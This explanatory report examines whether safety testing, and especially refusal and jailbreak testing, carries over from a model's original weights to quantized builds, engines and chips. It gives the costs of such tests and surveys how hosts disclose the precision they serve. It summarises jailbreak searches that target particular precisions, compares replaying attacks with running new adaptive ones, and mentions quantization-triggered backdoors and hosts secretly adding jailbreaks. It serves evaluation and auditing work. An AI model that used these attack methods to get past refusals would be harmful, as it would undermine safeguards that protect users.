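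Random search doesn't measure how often disagreements occur in ordinary use either. Random prompts rarely get past the safeguards at any precision, so the two versions have few chances to differ. Kaya's fixed jailbreaks better show what happens when people reuse known attacks. Most of the labels that changed on those jailbreaks in the 4-bit Llama build went from compliance to refusal.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes the same general criticism of automated red-teaming, that it finds where a model fails without measuring how probable the failure is. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a method that estimates this probability for a precisely defined population of prompts. They tested it on excessively long and repetitive replies, not on refusals, and caution that the results don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs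 in deployment.

PrecisionDiff also found prompts that FP16 refused and BF16 answered. With 200 steps, it found them for 52 to 72% of requests, compared with 62 to 92% for prompts that BF16 refused and FP16 answered. Wang and colleagues suggest that refusals are more reliable in BF16 because developers usually train models in that format, but Llama-2 had more of these failures in BF16 than in FP16. An operator who switches from BF16 to FP16 may therefore remove some weaknesses and introduce others.

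The labels are crude because the program looks for set phrases in the first sentence of a reply. A reply that opens by agreeing to help but contains nothing useful counts as a successful jailbreak, and one that opens with a refusal but then gives harmful content counts as safe. The results therefore don't show how many disagreements involved dangerous information.

The choice of models and formats limits the results further. All five models are old and small, and none of the tests used a 4-bit build. The 99.5% compares INT8 with INT16, a format that hosts can't declare on OpenRouter. Comparing INT8 with BF16 would be more useful to a developer. The team also proposes that training with 4-bit weights may protect a model, because Guanaco was trained this way and had the lowest success rates. Guanaco did have the lowest rates in the 200-step tests, but in the main results Llama-2's rates were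 lower in all three comparisons.

Even a perfectly labelled disagreement would prove only that the two versions differ on at least one prompt. Changing the graphics chip can also make one model label the same input differently, according to *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026). To justify a new round of red-teaming, an auditor needs some reason to think that attackers will find the new failures or that ordinary users will run into them.

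### A newer model in 4 bits

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, studied Qwen3-4B, a more recent model, and included 4-bit builds. They first ran four benchmarks of 300 prompts each, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge:

| Measure | BF16 | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows explicit instructions (InFoBench) | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Handles real users' harmless requests (WildChat) | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |
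| Complies with requests to deceive (DeceptionBench) | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Complies with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |

The INT4 build complied with requests to deceive 11.0 percentage points more often than the original. If the two sets of replies were independent samples, the margin of error would be about 8 points, so this increase is probably real. The 4.3-point rise on SORRY-Bench is within its margin of error of about 6 points. The AWQ build complied with fewer of those requests than the original, so the results don't support a general claim that 4-bit builds refuse less. Agnihotri and colleagues ran each benchmark with a single random seed and acknowledge calculating no confidence intervals.

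The smaller Qwen3-1.7B changed more, but the change is harder to interpret. Its compliance rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 56.7% to 77.6% in INT4, while the share of repetitive, incoherent replies rose from 3% to 42%. Some of the apparent compliance may therefore be nonsense.

The team then searched for a single attack that would work on many requests, but only against the INT4 build of Qwen3-4B. The weights were unmodified, unlike the prepared ones in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), which misbehave once somebody quantizes them. The search used 24 requests from SORRY-Bench, and the team tested the result on the other 426:

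| Judge and condition | BF16 complies | INT4 complies | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no attack | 35.92% | 44.13% | 8.22 |
| Language model, with attack | 32.63% | 46.24% | 13.62 |
| Refusal phrases, no attack | 38.26% | 46.24% | 7.98 |
| Refusal phrases, with attack | 44.60% | 80.05% | 35.45 |

The language-model judge is the stronger of the two because it checks whether a reply fulfils the harmful request. By its labels, the attack widened the gap from 8.22 to 13.62 points, mostly because the BF16 model complied with 14 fewer requests, while the INT4 build complied with only 9 more. Someone who wanted harmful answers from the INT4 build would have gained little from this attack.

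The phrase-matching judge gave 35.45 points because it counts any reply without a typical refusal phrase as compliance. The search had rewarded replies just for beginning agreeably, and it produced many of them. In a sample of 64 requests, the number of INT4 replies that opened with "Sure" rose from 2 to 37. Across all 426 requests, the phrase judge counted 341 INT4 replies as compliant, while the language-model judge found harmful content in only 197. The language-model judge, which is the stronger of the two, therefore found no harmful content in at least 144 of the replies that the phrase judge counted as compliant. PrecisionDiff relies on a similar phrase test, so its success rates may also be inflated.

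Chance could also explain part of the wider gap. If churn was as high as in Kaya's jailbreak test, each gap has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the attack widened the gap by only 5.4 points. Agnihotri and colleagues also didn't search for attacks that work only on the BF16 model, so they can't tell whether INT4 is easier to attack or just vulnerable to different attacks.

### Replaying old prompts or searching again

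A red team can check a new build by replaying the prompts that defeated the reference model or by repeating the search, with attackers adapting their prompts to the new build's replies. A replayed prompt that works confirms that the new build has that weakness, but if it fails, a slightly different prompt may still succeed. Replay also can't reveal weaknesses that exist only in the new build.

Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024), in *HarmLevelBench*, provide a direct comparison, though on an old model, Vicuna 13B. They ran three automated attacks on the original model and replayed the resulting prompts on an AWQ build. They then ran the same attacks afresh on that build. The table gives the share of 56 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded, according to human raters:

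| Attack | Original, search | AWQ, replay | AWQ, new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 94.6% | 66.1% | 85.7% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 71.4% | 92.9% |
| GCG | 92.9% | 42.9% | 66.1% |

Replay would have alerted an auditor to serious weaknesses, but it missed 11 to 13 of the successes that each new search achieved. Belkhiter and colleagues interpret the low replay figures as a sign that quantized models resist transferred attacks better. But much of the drop probably occurred simply because the search had fitted the prompts to the original model. The AWQ build was still somewhat harder than the original to break with a new search.

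The size of the difference between replay and a new search is uncertain. A GPT model also judged the replies, and by its ratings a new search produced full compliance more often than replay for PAIR, but less often for the other two attacks. The human ratings deserve more weight, but 56 requests to one model can't establish how often attacks generally carry over.

Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that ordinary red-teaming can produce prompts that work at only one precision. They ran a standard automated attack on the FP16 version without trying to keep the BF16 version refusing. For 50% of requests on Vicuna and 8% on Llama-2, the attack still found a prompt that the FP16 version answered and the BF16 version refused. Prompts that only narrowly succeed are the most likely to fail on replay, so a red team should also save variants that work more reliably.

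Attacks carry over less well between different models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) covers attacks hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Attacks developed on Qwen3-4B succeeded about 25 to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Builds of one model share nearly all their learned behaviour, so replaying attacks should work better between them than between separate models.

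A model that resists a fixed set of prompts can still be vulnerable to attacks that adapt to it. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences for Qwen3-4B that stopped most fixed attacks failed in up to 50% of cases when the attacks adapted to them. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found that fixed templates almost never worked on two recent Anthropic models, while adaptive searches succeeded on roughly 5 to 9% of harmful requests. Franco's templates were generic, whereas a developer replaying its own red team's prompts starts with attacks known to work on the reference model.

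Replaying red-team prompts takes little enough compute that a developer can do it on every build it publishes. If the service samples its replies, each prompt needs several attempts. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and the highest possible score across ten attempts. The developer should also replay prompts that worked on the reference model before it was fixed, since rounding might undo the fix.

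A new search takes much more computing. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes adaptive searches as feasible for a handful of prompts but prohibitive across a large set of attacks and goals. Searching a single small model takes only modest computing, however. PrecisionDiff took about seven and a half minutes per successful request on Vicuna with two graphics chips, and Agnihotri and colleagues' search took three hours with four chips. A developer could afford an automated search on its most widely used 4-bit build, even if it can't pay human red-teamers to start again.

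A red team with limited time also has conditions other than precision to test, such as the system prompt. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) replayed fixed jailbreaks at constant precision, changing only the system prompt. With an ordinary instruction about personality, the success rate of one attack on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%. Another attack on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2%. A red team that replays its prompts on a 4-bit build should therefore use the system prompt that the build's users will have, or it may miss a larger change than the one caused by precision.

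## What testing every configuration would cost

Suppose, for illustration, that people run a model in six weight formats, on three engines and three types of chip, with two cache formats. A developer repeating its safety tests on every configuration would have to test 6 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 of them. The cost depends much more on the kind of test than on the number of configurations. A computer can repeat a refusal test in minutes, while a team of experts may need weeks to test each configuration.

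### Covering pairs of settings

Software engineers often avoid testing every combination by using pairwise coverage. They choose a set of runs in which every pair of settings appears together at least once. The example has 69 such pairs, including format 1 with engine B and chip 2 with an 8-bit cache, and 18 runs can cover them all. No plan can use fewer, because six formats and three chips already make 18 pairs and each run covers only one of those. In the plan below, each row applies to two formats, so its nine cells describe 18 runs:

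| Weight format | Chip 1 | Chip 2 | Chip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | Engine A, 8-bit cache | Engine B, 16-bit cache | Engine C, 16-bit cache |
| 2 and 5 | Engine C, 16-bit cache | Engine A, 16-bit cache | Engine B, 8-bit cache |
| 3 and 6 | Engine B, 16-bit cache | Engine C, 8-bit cache | Engine A, 16-bit cache |

Testing every configuration would catch faults caused by combining a particular format with a particular engine. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely case. A build of Llama 3.3 70B with 4-bit weights scored 17.7% on a set of capability benchmarks in vLLM, compared with 57.2% for the BF16 model. A spot check in Transformers showed a much smaller drop, so the team suspected a bug in vLLM. An auditor who tested the build only in Transformers would have missed most of the drop.

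Pairwise coverage can miss faults that appear only when three particular settings are combined. The plan includes only 18 of the 54 combinations of format, engine and chip, and it never runs format 1 in engine B on chip 1, for example. Such a fault could plausibly occur in the routine that vLLM uses to expand FP8 weights on Ampere chips, where it would affect only that combination of format, engine and chip generation.

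Some of the 108 combinations can't run at all. Suppose the formats are BF16, FP8, INT8, INT4, NVFP4 and Q4_K_M, the engines are vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and llama.cpp, and the chips are the A100, H100 and B200. The developer can then remove:

- 24 combinations that would need llama.cpp to load FP8, INT8, INT4 or NVFP4 builds made for data-centre engines;
- 6 that would need TensorRT-LLM to load Q4_K_M;
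- 6 that pair TensorRT-LLM with FP8 on the A100, or with NVFP4 on the A100 or H100;
- 2 that pair vLLM with INT8 on the B200.

At most 70 configurations remain. The pairwise plan still needs almost as many tests, because nearly every format runs on every chip in at least one engine, but the developer has to rearrange the plan to avoid the configurations that don't run.

### How many prompts each build needs

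A refusal test on a build needs enough prompts to distinguish a real shift from chance. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a standard formula to comparisons between a quantized build and its original. They developed it for benchmark accuracy, but it works equally well for refusals:

1. Give both builds the same prompts. Score a prompt +1 if only the original refuses, −1 if only the quantized build refuses, and 0 if they agree.
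2. The average score is the shift. If churn is *c*, the variance of a single score is at most *c*, so the standard error of the average over *n* prompts is at most √(*c*/*n*).
3. To limit false alarms to 5%, report a shift only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.
4. To catch a real shift 80% of the time, the true shift has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold.

The smallest shift that the test reliably detects is therefore 2.80 × √(*c*/*n*), so the number of prompts needed is *n* = 7.85 × *c* / shift². With 10% churn, detecting a 3-point shift takes 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.03², or about 870 prompts. Detecting a 5-point shift takes about 310.

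Testing many builds creates more chances for a false alarm. If 20 builds are all harmless and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have shifted. A simple correction divides the 5% error rate by 20, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors. Detecting a 3-point shift then takes about 1,660 prompts per build:

| Churn | 5-point shift, one build | 3-point shift, one build | 3-point shift, 20 builds |
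|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 160 | 440 | 830 |
| 10% | 310 | 870 | 1,660 |
| 17% | 530 | 1,480 | 2,820 |

The last row matches the churn in Kaya's jailbreak test of 4-bit Llama. Nobody knows the churn before running the test, so Zhuang and colleagues recommend committing to an assumed value and checking it afterwards. Suppose a developer assumes 10% and then finds that the labels changed on 100 of 870 prompts. The observed churn is 11.5%, with a 95% confidence interval that extends to about 13.8%. At 13.8% churn, the smallest shift the test can reliably detect is 3.5 points instead of 3.0.

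The formula requires independent prompts, so ten rewordings of one request don't count as ten prompts. It also requires that nothing else differ between the two runs. When Zhuang and colleagues changed the wording around the questions in a knowledge test, scores moved by 2 to 10 points, while quantization changed accuracy by at most 3.2 points on any of their benchmarks. They used only 50 questions for each wording, so some of that variation is due to chance, but an auditor should still settle on one wording first and use it in both runs.

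Kaya got a misleading result from a small sample when comparing the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B with a BF16 copy that contained the same rounding errors. The two should have behaved almost identically, but on the first 150 prompts, harmful replies rose by 0.7 points in the copy and 4.7 in the 4-bit build. On all 562 prompts, the increases were 4.8 and 6.2.

### Why equivalence needs its own calculation

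A test with the prompt counts above can detect a shift, but finding none doesn't rule one out. With 10% churn and 310 prompts, a test would miss a true 3-point shift about 60% of the time.

A developer who wants to reuse the BF16 results needs an equivalence test like Kaya's. With Kaya's limit of 5 points in either direction, the test needs about 340 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing a build with no true shift. It needs about 690 if the true shift is 2 points, because that is closer to the limit. Tightening the limit to 3 points raises the number for a build with no shift to about 950.

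### The price of an automated refusal test

Suppose each judge call uses 1,000 input tokens, for the instructions, the request and the reply, and 50 output tokens. *TraceBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. One judgement then costs $0.0065, and 870 judgements cost less than $6. With MiniMax-M2.7, which is on the same list, they would cost about 30 cents, though a developer would first have to check its accuracy. A judge that writes out its reasoning would cost several times more.

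Generating the replies is also cheap. In Kurtić and colleagues' tests, a 70-billion-weight model in BF16 completed 3.5 requests per second on four H100s, with 1,024-token replies. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the price of an H100 at $2.50 per hour, so four cost $10 per hour.

Running 1,660 prompts on each of 20 builds and the BF16 original produces 34,860 replies. Generating them takes less than three hours and costs about $28, and judging them with GPT-5.5 costs about $227.

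Even testing all 108 configurations would be affordable on these assumptions. Correcting for 107 comparisons raises the number of prompts needed to about 2,100 per configuration, or roughly 226,000 replies in total. The judge would cost about $1,470, and the chips would cost about $180 if every configuration ran as fast and as cheaply as BF16 on the H100s. The number of configurations is therefore a weak reason not to repeat automated refusal tests.

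Staff time costs more than computing. A developer has to obtain the right chips, install each engine, check the chat template and investigate odd results. If this takes half a day per configuration, the staff time for 108 configurations costs about $65,000 at $150 an hour. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, assumes that rate for skilled technical work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. The article covers a study of machine-learning research, not safety testing.

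People also have to check the judge. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand. At one minute per reply, that would take more than 13 hours and cost $2,000 at the same rate. The human labels would cost far more than all the judge calls for the same build.

### Tests of what agents can do

Dangerous-capability tests often use agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Every step adds to the text that the model has to read. Ordinary agent benchmarks give a rough idea of the cost:

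| Benchmark | What one evaluation includes | Price |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | General tasks for an assistant | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | 7 machine-learning research tasks | $140 to $840 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 data-science competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

These prices come from Hugging Face. The ranges are wide because the price depends on the model, the number of tokens it may use and the software that turns it into an agent. For many benchmarks, the prices also reflect what companies charge outsiders to use their models, so a developer that runs its own model may pay less.

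*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts at agent tasks for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. At that price, 870 attempts would cost about $1,600, compared with less than $6 for judging 870 refusals. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) finds that one pass over another benchmark, SWE-bench Multimodal, can cost more than $2,200.

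A developer could easily afford $800 for each of five builds, but the results might not be precise enough to compare them. If 10% of 50 tasks change outcome between two builds, a test can reliably detect only differences of at least 12.5 percentage points. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the share of tasks that change may be higher. Running every task eight times would reduce this noise, but Hugging Face estimates that it would raise the cost of the whole leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000.

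Limiting the number of tokens per attempt saves money but can make a model look less capable than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that agents solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only when given more than 10 million tokens. No model it tested completed one 20-hour exercise with fewer than 30 million, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. If nearly all of those tokens were input, 30 million would cost $15 to $150 at GPT-5.5's prices, depending on how much of the input the service could reuse from earlier steps. Ten attempts at the exercise on each of five builds would cost $750 to $7,500.

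These costs are another reason to run capability tests once, on the reference model, with its refusals removed and a generous token budget. The developer could spend the money saved on more attempts, which would give a better estimate of the most the model can do.

### Experts and human volunteers

Expert assessments cost much more because people do most of the work. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations to assess its models. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. At 160 hours per person each month and $150 an hour, that work would cost about $576,000. This figure is an estimate based on hours, not the contract price.

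Apollo will study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and much of its evidence will come from training and from use inside the company. Repeating the whole project for an FP8 build would mostly repeat work on the same training process. METR already separates some of its costly assessments from individual releases. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whole companies, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of with each public model.

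A red team that only looks for jailbreaks needs less time. Five experts working for two weeks would cost $60,000 at the same hourly rate. Unlike Apollo's project, this work could reveal weaknesses specific to one build, so there is more reason to repeat it. Testing all 108 configurations this way would cost about $6.5 million.

Human uplift trials measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task by comparing volunteers who have access to the model with volunteers who have only ordinary resources. Comparing two builds this way would take a very large number of volunteers. Researchers can give both builds the same prompt, but a volunteer who has done a task once is no longer new to it. Each build therefore needs its own group, and differences between people add noise to the comparison.

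Suppose 30% of volunteers succeed with the BF16 model and 40% with a quantized build. Detecting this difference with 80% power requires about 350 people in each group. A 3-point difference would require about 3,760 per group. If volunteers worked for eight hours at $50 an hour, a group of 350 would cost about $140,000 in pay alone. These rates are illustrative, but lower pay wouldn't make it easier to recruit hundreds of suitable volunteers for every build.

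### Delays and engine updates

Automated tests don't have to delay a release much. Kapoor and Stroebl cut agent evaluations from weeks to hours by running them on hundreds of virtual machines at once. Human testers are harder to add than machines. One red team that spends two weeks on each of five builds needs ten weeks, and finishing in two weeks would take five such teams, or 25 experts. A developer could release the BF16 model first and add other builds as their tests finish, but outsiders may publish their own 4-bit versions in the meantime.

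Engine updates make testing a recurring expense. An update can change the arithmetic without changing the build, and a new kernel may contain a bug. To check whether an update has made the model worse, Kübler and colleagues recommend a one-sided version of the test that Kaya used on changed labels. This version detects only an excess of changes for the worse.

Results with Llama 3.1 8B show why counting changed answers isn't enough. Repeating a run in the same engine, or changing the engine, the type of chip or the number of chips, altered 1.3% to 2.8% of the scores but caused no significant loss of accuracy. Switching to an FP8 cache lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, which was a significant loss. The benchmarks contained more than 25,000 questions, and a refusal test with 1,000 prompts would be too small to detect such a change.

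After an update, the developer can reuse the old label for any reply whose text hasn't changed and judge only the rest. This saves a lot of judging if the update barely affects the arithmetic, but little when comparing a quantized build with the original, because even 8-bit builds usually word their replies differently.

*How we measure alignment* describes fixed safety tests that OpenAI repeats across model generations and deployments. The company acknowledges that it can't put a model in every possible environment. A developer with such a system could run its tests on another build without designing new ones.

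### Ways to spend less

The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to test the BF16 model once and compare every build with those results. Twenty builds then require 21 runs instead of 40. If the developer also publishes a label for each prompt, other publishers can compare their own builds without repeating the BF16 run, as long as they use the same judge and chat template. The developer can do this without publishing harmful replies, as Kaya did by releasing every label under a prompt number and withholding the replies.

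Removing prompts whose answers are unlikely to change can also make a test smaller. Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama 3.1 8B ten times with some randomness and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This reduced the set from 12,032 questions to 6,807, which still included 86% of the questions whose answers changed with 4-bit weights and 89% of those whose answers changed with an FP8 cache.

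In a refusal test, the developer could keep only the prompts that the original sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Suppose 870 prompts produce 87 changed labels, and half of those prompts account for all 87. In the smaller set, churn doubles to 20% and a 3-point shift becomes a 6-point shift, so the test detects the shift equally well. But the smaller set no longer measures the overall refusal rate. It could also miss a build that starts complying with requests the original always refused, which may be the most serious failure. Judging the 435 omitted replies would cost less than $3, so trimming makes more sense for agent tests.

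A developer checking for small differences between builds can't shrink a test as far as results on ranking models suggest. Hugging Face reports that evaluators can shrink ordinary question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 and agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while keeping models in nearly the same order. But detecting a 3-point difference between two builds takes much more data than ranking models that differ widely. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) makes a related point about choosing agents on a fixed budget, noting that a test that reproduces a ranking may not identify the best choice.

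Sequential stopping means checking the results at points planned in advance and ending the test once the answer is clear. Checking five times at the ordinary 5% threshold raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. One simple solution is to check twice, with a 2.5% threshold each time. The test will then quickly detect a build whose refusals have collapsed, but it will usually run to the end on a harmless build unless the developer also allows an early stop for equivalence. Stopping halfway through 870 agent attempts would save about $800. *EarlyEval* proposes another form of early stopping, based on predicting the outcome of an agent's attempt before it finishes.

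Weighting builds by user share is most useful for allocating experts' time. If one build handles 60% of a developer's conversations, two weeks of red-teaming on it will probably protect more people than two weeks on a build that handles 3%. The developer's traffic records show these shares. Developers have little reason to leave less-used builds out of automated tests, because each adds only a few dollars of computing. For the same reason, a screen such as Kadadekar's index of refusal wording is most useful for choosing which builds the experts examine.

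Replaying saved red-team prompts is also inexpensive. With 500 prompts and ten attempts at each, one build produces 5,000 replies, which cost about $33 to judge. Replaying prompts can't substitute for a new search, but an automated search of a small model is inexpensive too. Agnihotri and colleagues ran one on four A100s, and it would cost $30 even at Hugging Face's price for the newer H100. Searching a much larger model would take more chips and time.

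### A budget for five builds

Consider a developer that has fully tested a 70-billion-weight model in BF16 and serves five quantized builds of it. It wants to detect 3-point shifts and expects 10% churn. Correcting for five comparisons, it needs about 1,300 prompts per test. The table uses the prices above and shows the extra cost of repeating each kind of evaluation on all five builds:

| Evaluation | Assumption | Five builds |
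|---|---|---|
| Refusal and over-refusal tests | 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts, including a new BF16 run | $115 |
| Replay of red-team prompts | 500 prompts, ten attempts each | $180 |
| Human check of the judge | 200 replies per build, one minute each | $2,500 |
| Setup and analysis | Two working days per build | $12,000 |
| Agent benchmarks | Eight benchmarks, once per build | $4,000 |
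| Expert red-teaming | Five people for two weeks per build | $300,000 |
| Human uplift trial | 353 volunteers per build, eight hours each | $706,000 |

Repeating everything would cost about $1.02 million, 98% of it for the red teams and the uplift trial. The first four rows come to about $14,800, nearly all of it for staff. Adding one more round of expert red-teaming, on the most widely used build, would bring that to about $75,000. Under that plan, the developer would rely on its BF16 results for agent capabilities and human uplift.

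Staff costs are the least certain part of this budget. A developer with an automated testing system might need two hours to set up a build instead of two days, while one that had never used a particular engine might need a week. Even a tenfold increase in the price of the judge would add only about $2,400.

If the developer updates its engines every month, repeating the refusal tests and the replay would cost about $3,600 a year in computing. Half a day of staff time per update would add $7,200. Bringing the red team back after every update would cost $720,000 a year for a single build.

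## Who knows the precision in use, and what rules require

A developer can plan tests for the builds people use only if it knows which builds those are. It knows this for its own service, but once it releases the weights, other companies and individuals choose the number formats, and none of them can see every choice that affects a reply.

### What each party can know, test and change

| Party | Knows | Can test | Can change |
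|---|---|---|---|
| Developer serving its own model | Weights, formats, engines, chips and traffic | Every configuration it serves, using its own red team's prompts | Everything |
| Third-party host | Its own formats, engines, chips and traffic | Every configuration it serves, but often without the developer's prompts | Build, cache format, engine and chips |
| Publisher of a quantized copy | How it made the file | The file, in the engines it has | The file and its description |
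| User running that copy | The file, the program and its settings | That one configuration | The file, the program and its settings |

The party that changes a model's number format is the only one certain to know about the change, and it can usually test the result before anyone else uses it. That is a good reason to make that party responsible for testing.

Publishers have a harder task because they don't control how people run their files. A publisher might test a file with a 16-bit cache, and a user might then load it in another engine with a 4-bit cache. It is reasonable to expect publishers to test under the default settings of the program that most of their users run, and to state those settings. Someone who converts dozens of models with a script may not have time to do even that much testing.

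A developer that releases weights also bears some responsibility for copies it can foresee. Given the defaults in llama.cpp and Ollama, it can predict that many people will run a Q4_K_M build, even if it can't predict whose build they will use.

People who run a model themselves can look up its numerical precision, but they can't tell from a few conversations whether its refusals have changed. API customers see only the model's name and whatever the host publishes about it.

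### What developers and hosts disclose

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined how nine developers and seven hosting companies document changes to the models they serve. Abraham scored each company's public documents and API on a fixed list of questions, and Bucknall checked whether the evidence supported the scores. These are some of the results for developers:

| What the developer provides | Developers, out of 9 |
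|---|---|
| Dated or versioned model names in its API | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documentation of a name that always refers to one fixed version | 5 |
| The exact version that it evaluated for safety | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the API serves the evaluated version | 0 |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which reports its safety tests, calls the models "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card doesn't specify which one produced the results. Google, Meta and xAI also name a model family instead of an exact version. DeepSeek, which releases its weights, and Mistral scored zero on all seven questions about linking safety results to the version served.

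Anthropic came closest to evaluating the model that customers use. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company says it ran its evaluations on the final released version. However, some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the most a model can do, but it means that not all of those scores describe the released model.

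Even an exact version name would not be enough to identify the precision. Anthropic serves the same Claude models on three kinds of chip, so one name can cover several precision configurations. The scoring covered version names but not number formats, so it doesn't show how many system cards state a precision. Omitting the precision from a card isn't evidence of a mismatch, since the developer may have tested exactly what it serves.

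Of the seven hosts, only Together AI publishes the precision of each model. Abraham and Bucknall found that it serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, while Groq serves the same model without disclosing the precision. They conclude that the other hosts could publish this information too, since Together AI does. Some hosts may declare a precision on a marketplace such as OpenRouter but not in their own documentation.

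Replicate, another host, identifies each deployed model by a hash, so an evaluator can record the hash during a test and later request the same version. A hash is much better than a name that can move to new weights, as "deepseek-chat" did through ten documented releases in nineteen months. But customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) examines the documentation of seven developers and six hosts and finds that none gave the public enough information to connect a safety evaluation with the system in use.

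### Detecting a change from outside

Outsiders who have a trusted copy of the weights can compare its replies with a host's. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin treat this as a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of observations could plausibly come from the same source. In outline, such a test works as follows:

1. Send a set of prompts to the trusted copy and sample several replies to each.
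2. Send the same prompts to the host, with the same sampling settings.
3. Calculate how much the two sets of replies differ.
4. Work out how much two sets from the trusted copy would differ by chance, and report a mismatch only if the host's replies differ by clearly more.

The team also released a million replies from five models, including quantized versions and commercial APIs. Other researchers can use these replies to check whether a new test detects known changes.

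Small changes take many more samples to detect. Suppose the trusted copy begins 60% of its replies to one prompt with "I", and a 4-bit build does so 55% of the time. An auditor who looked only at that word would need about 1,500 replies from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If an 8-bit build began 59% of its replies with "I", the auditor would need about 38,000 from each. Real tests compare much more of the text, so they need fewer replies, but 8-bit builds are still harder to detect than 4-bit ones.

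*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) shows how hard it can be to check which model a host is running. The test scores the host's reply to each prompt and ranks it against replies from a trusted copy of the model. If the host runs the same model, every rank should be about equally common. Too many high or low ranks suggest a different model.

The researchers tried this method and two others on 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. None reliably detected the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma, and their overall detection scores there were close to zero. The rank test did best in three of the four remaining cases. It also did best in all six cases in which the researchers simulated a host that secretly adds a jailbreak to every request.

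If an auditor fails to detect an 8-bit build, it may not matter much for safety, since Kaya found no significant shift in harmful replies at 8 bits. It would matter if the auditor missed a configuration like the FP8 E5M2 cache that Xu and colleagues tested, which reversed many refusals. Even an auditor who detects a change needs a conformance test with harmful requests to find out whether refusals have fallen.

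Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model to test a service against, so they can compare the service only with its own earlier replies or with another service that offers the same model. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* describes repeated tests over 30 days and a comparison of several services that host DeepSeek V3. Behaviour varied between those services, but the researchers couldn't attribute the differences to a particular cause, such as a different precision, an added safety filter or a hidden system prompt.

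Contracts can also discourage such tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or plausibly could. Cohere's terms forbid it explicitly, while the other five have broader clauses about competing products. Together AI also prohibits benchmarking, so its terms could deter customers from checking the precision it publishes.

### A precision error at Anthropic

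Even a developer with full access can fail to notice a fault in its own service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's replies worse in August and early September 2025. A precision error contributed to one of them.

By December 2024, the software running Claude on Google's TPU chips sometimes discarded the most probable next token when the temperature was zero. Claude computed the probabilities in BF16, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to FP32 to save time. Different parts of the software could then identify different tokens as the most probable.

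In a simplified example, the most probable token has a probability of 0.7020 in FP32. Between 0.5 and 1, BF16 can represent only multiples of about 0.0039, so it rounds the probability up to 0.7031. If one part of the program uses that rounded value as the cutoff and another compares the FP32 probability with it, the program discards the token because 0.7020 is too low. It then picks the second most probable token, which could turn a refusal into compliance. Anthropic reports lower quality but no safety failures.

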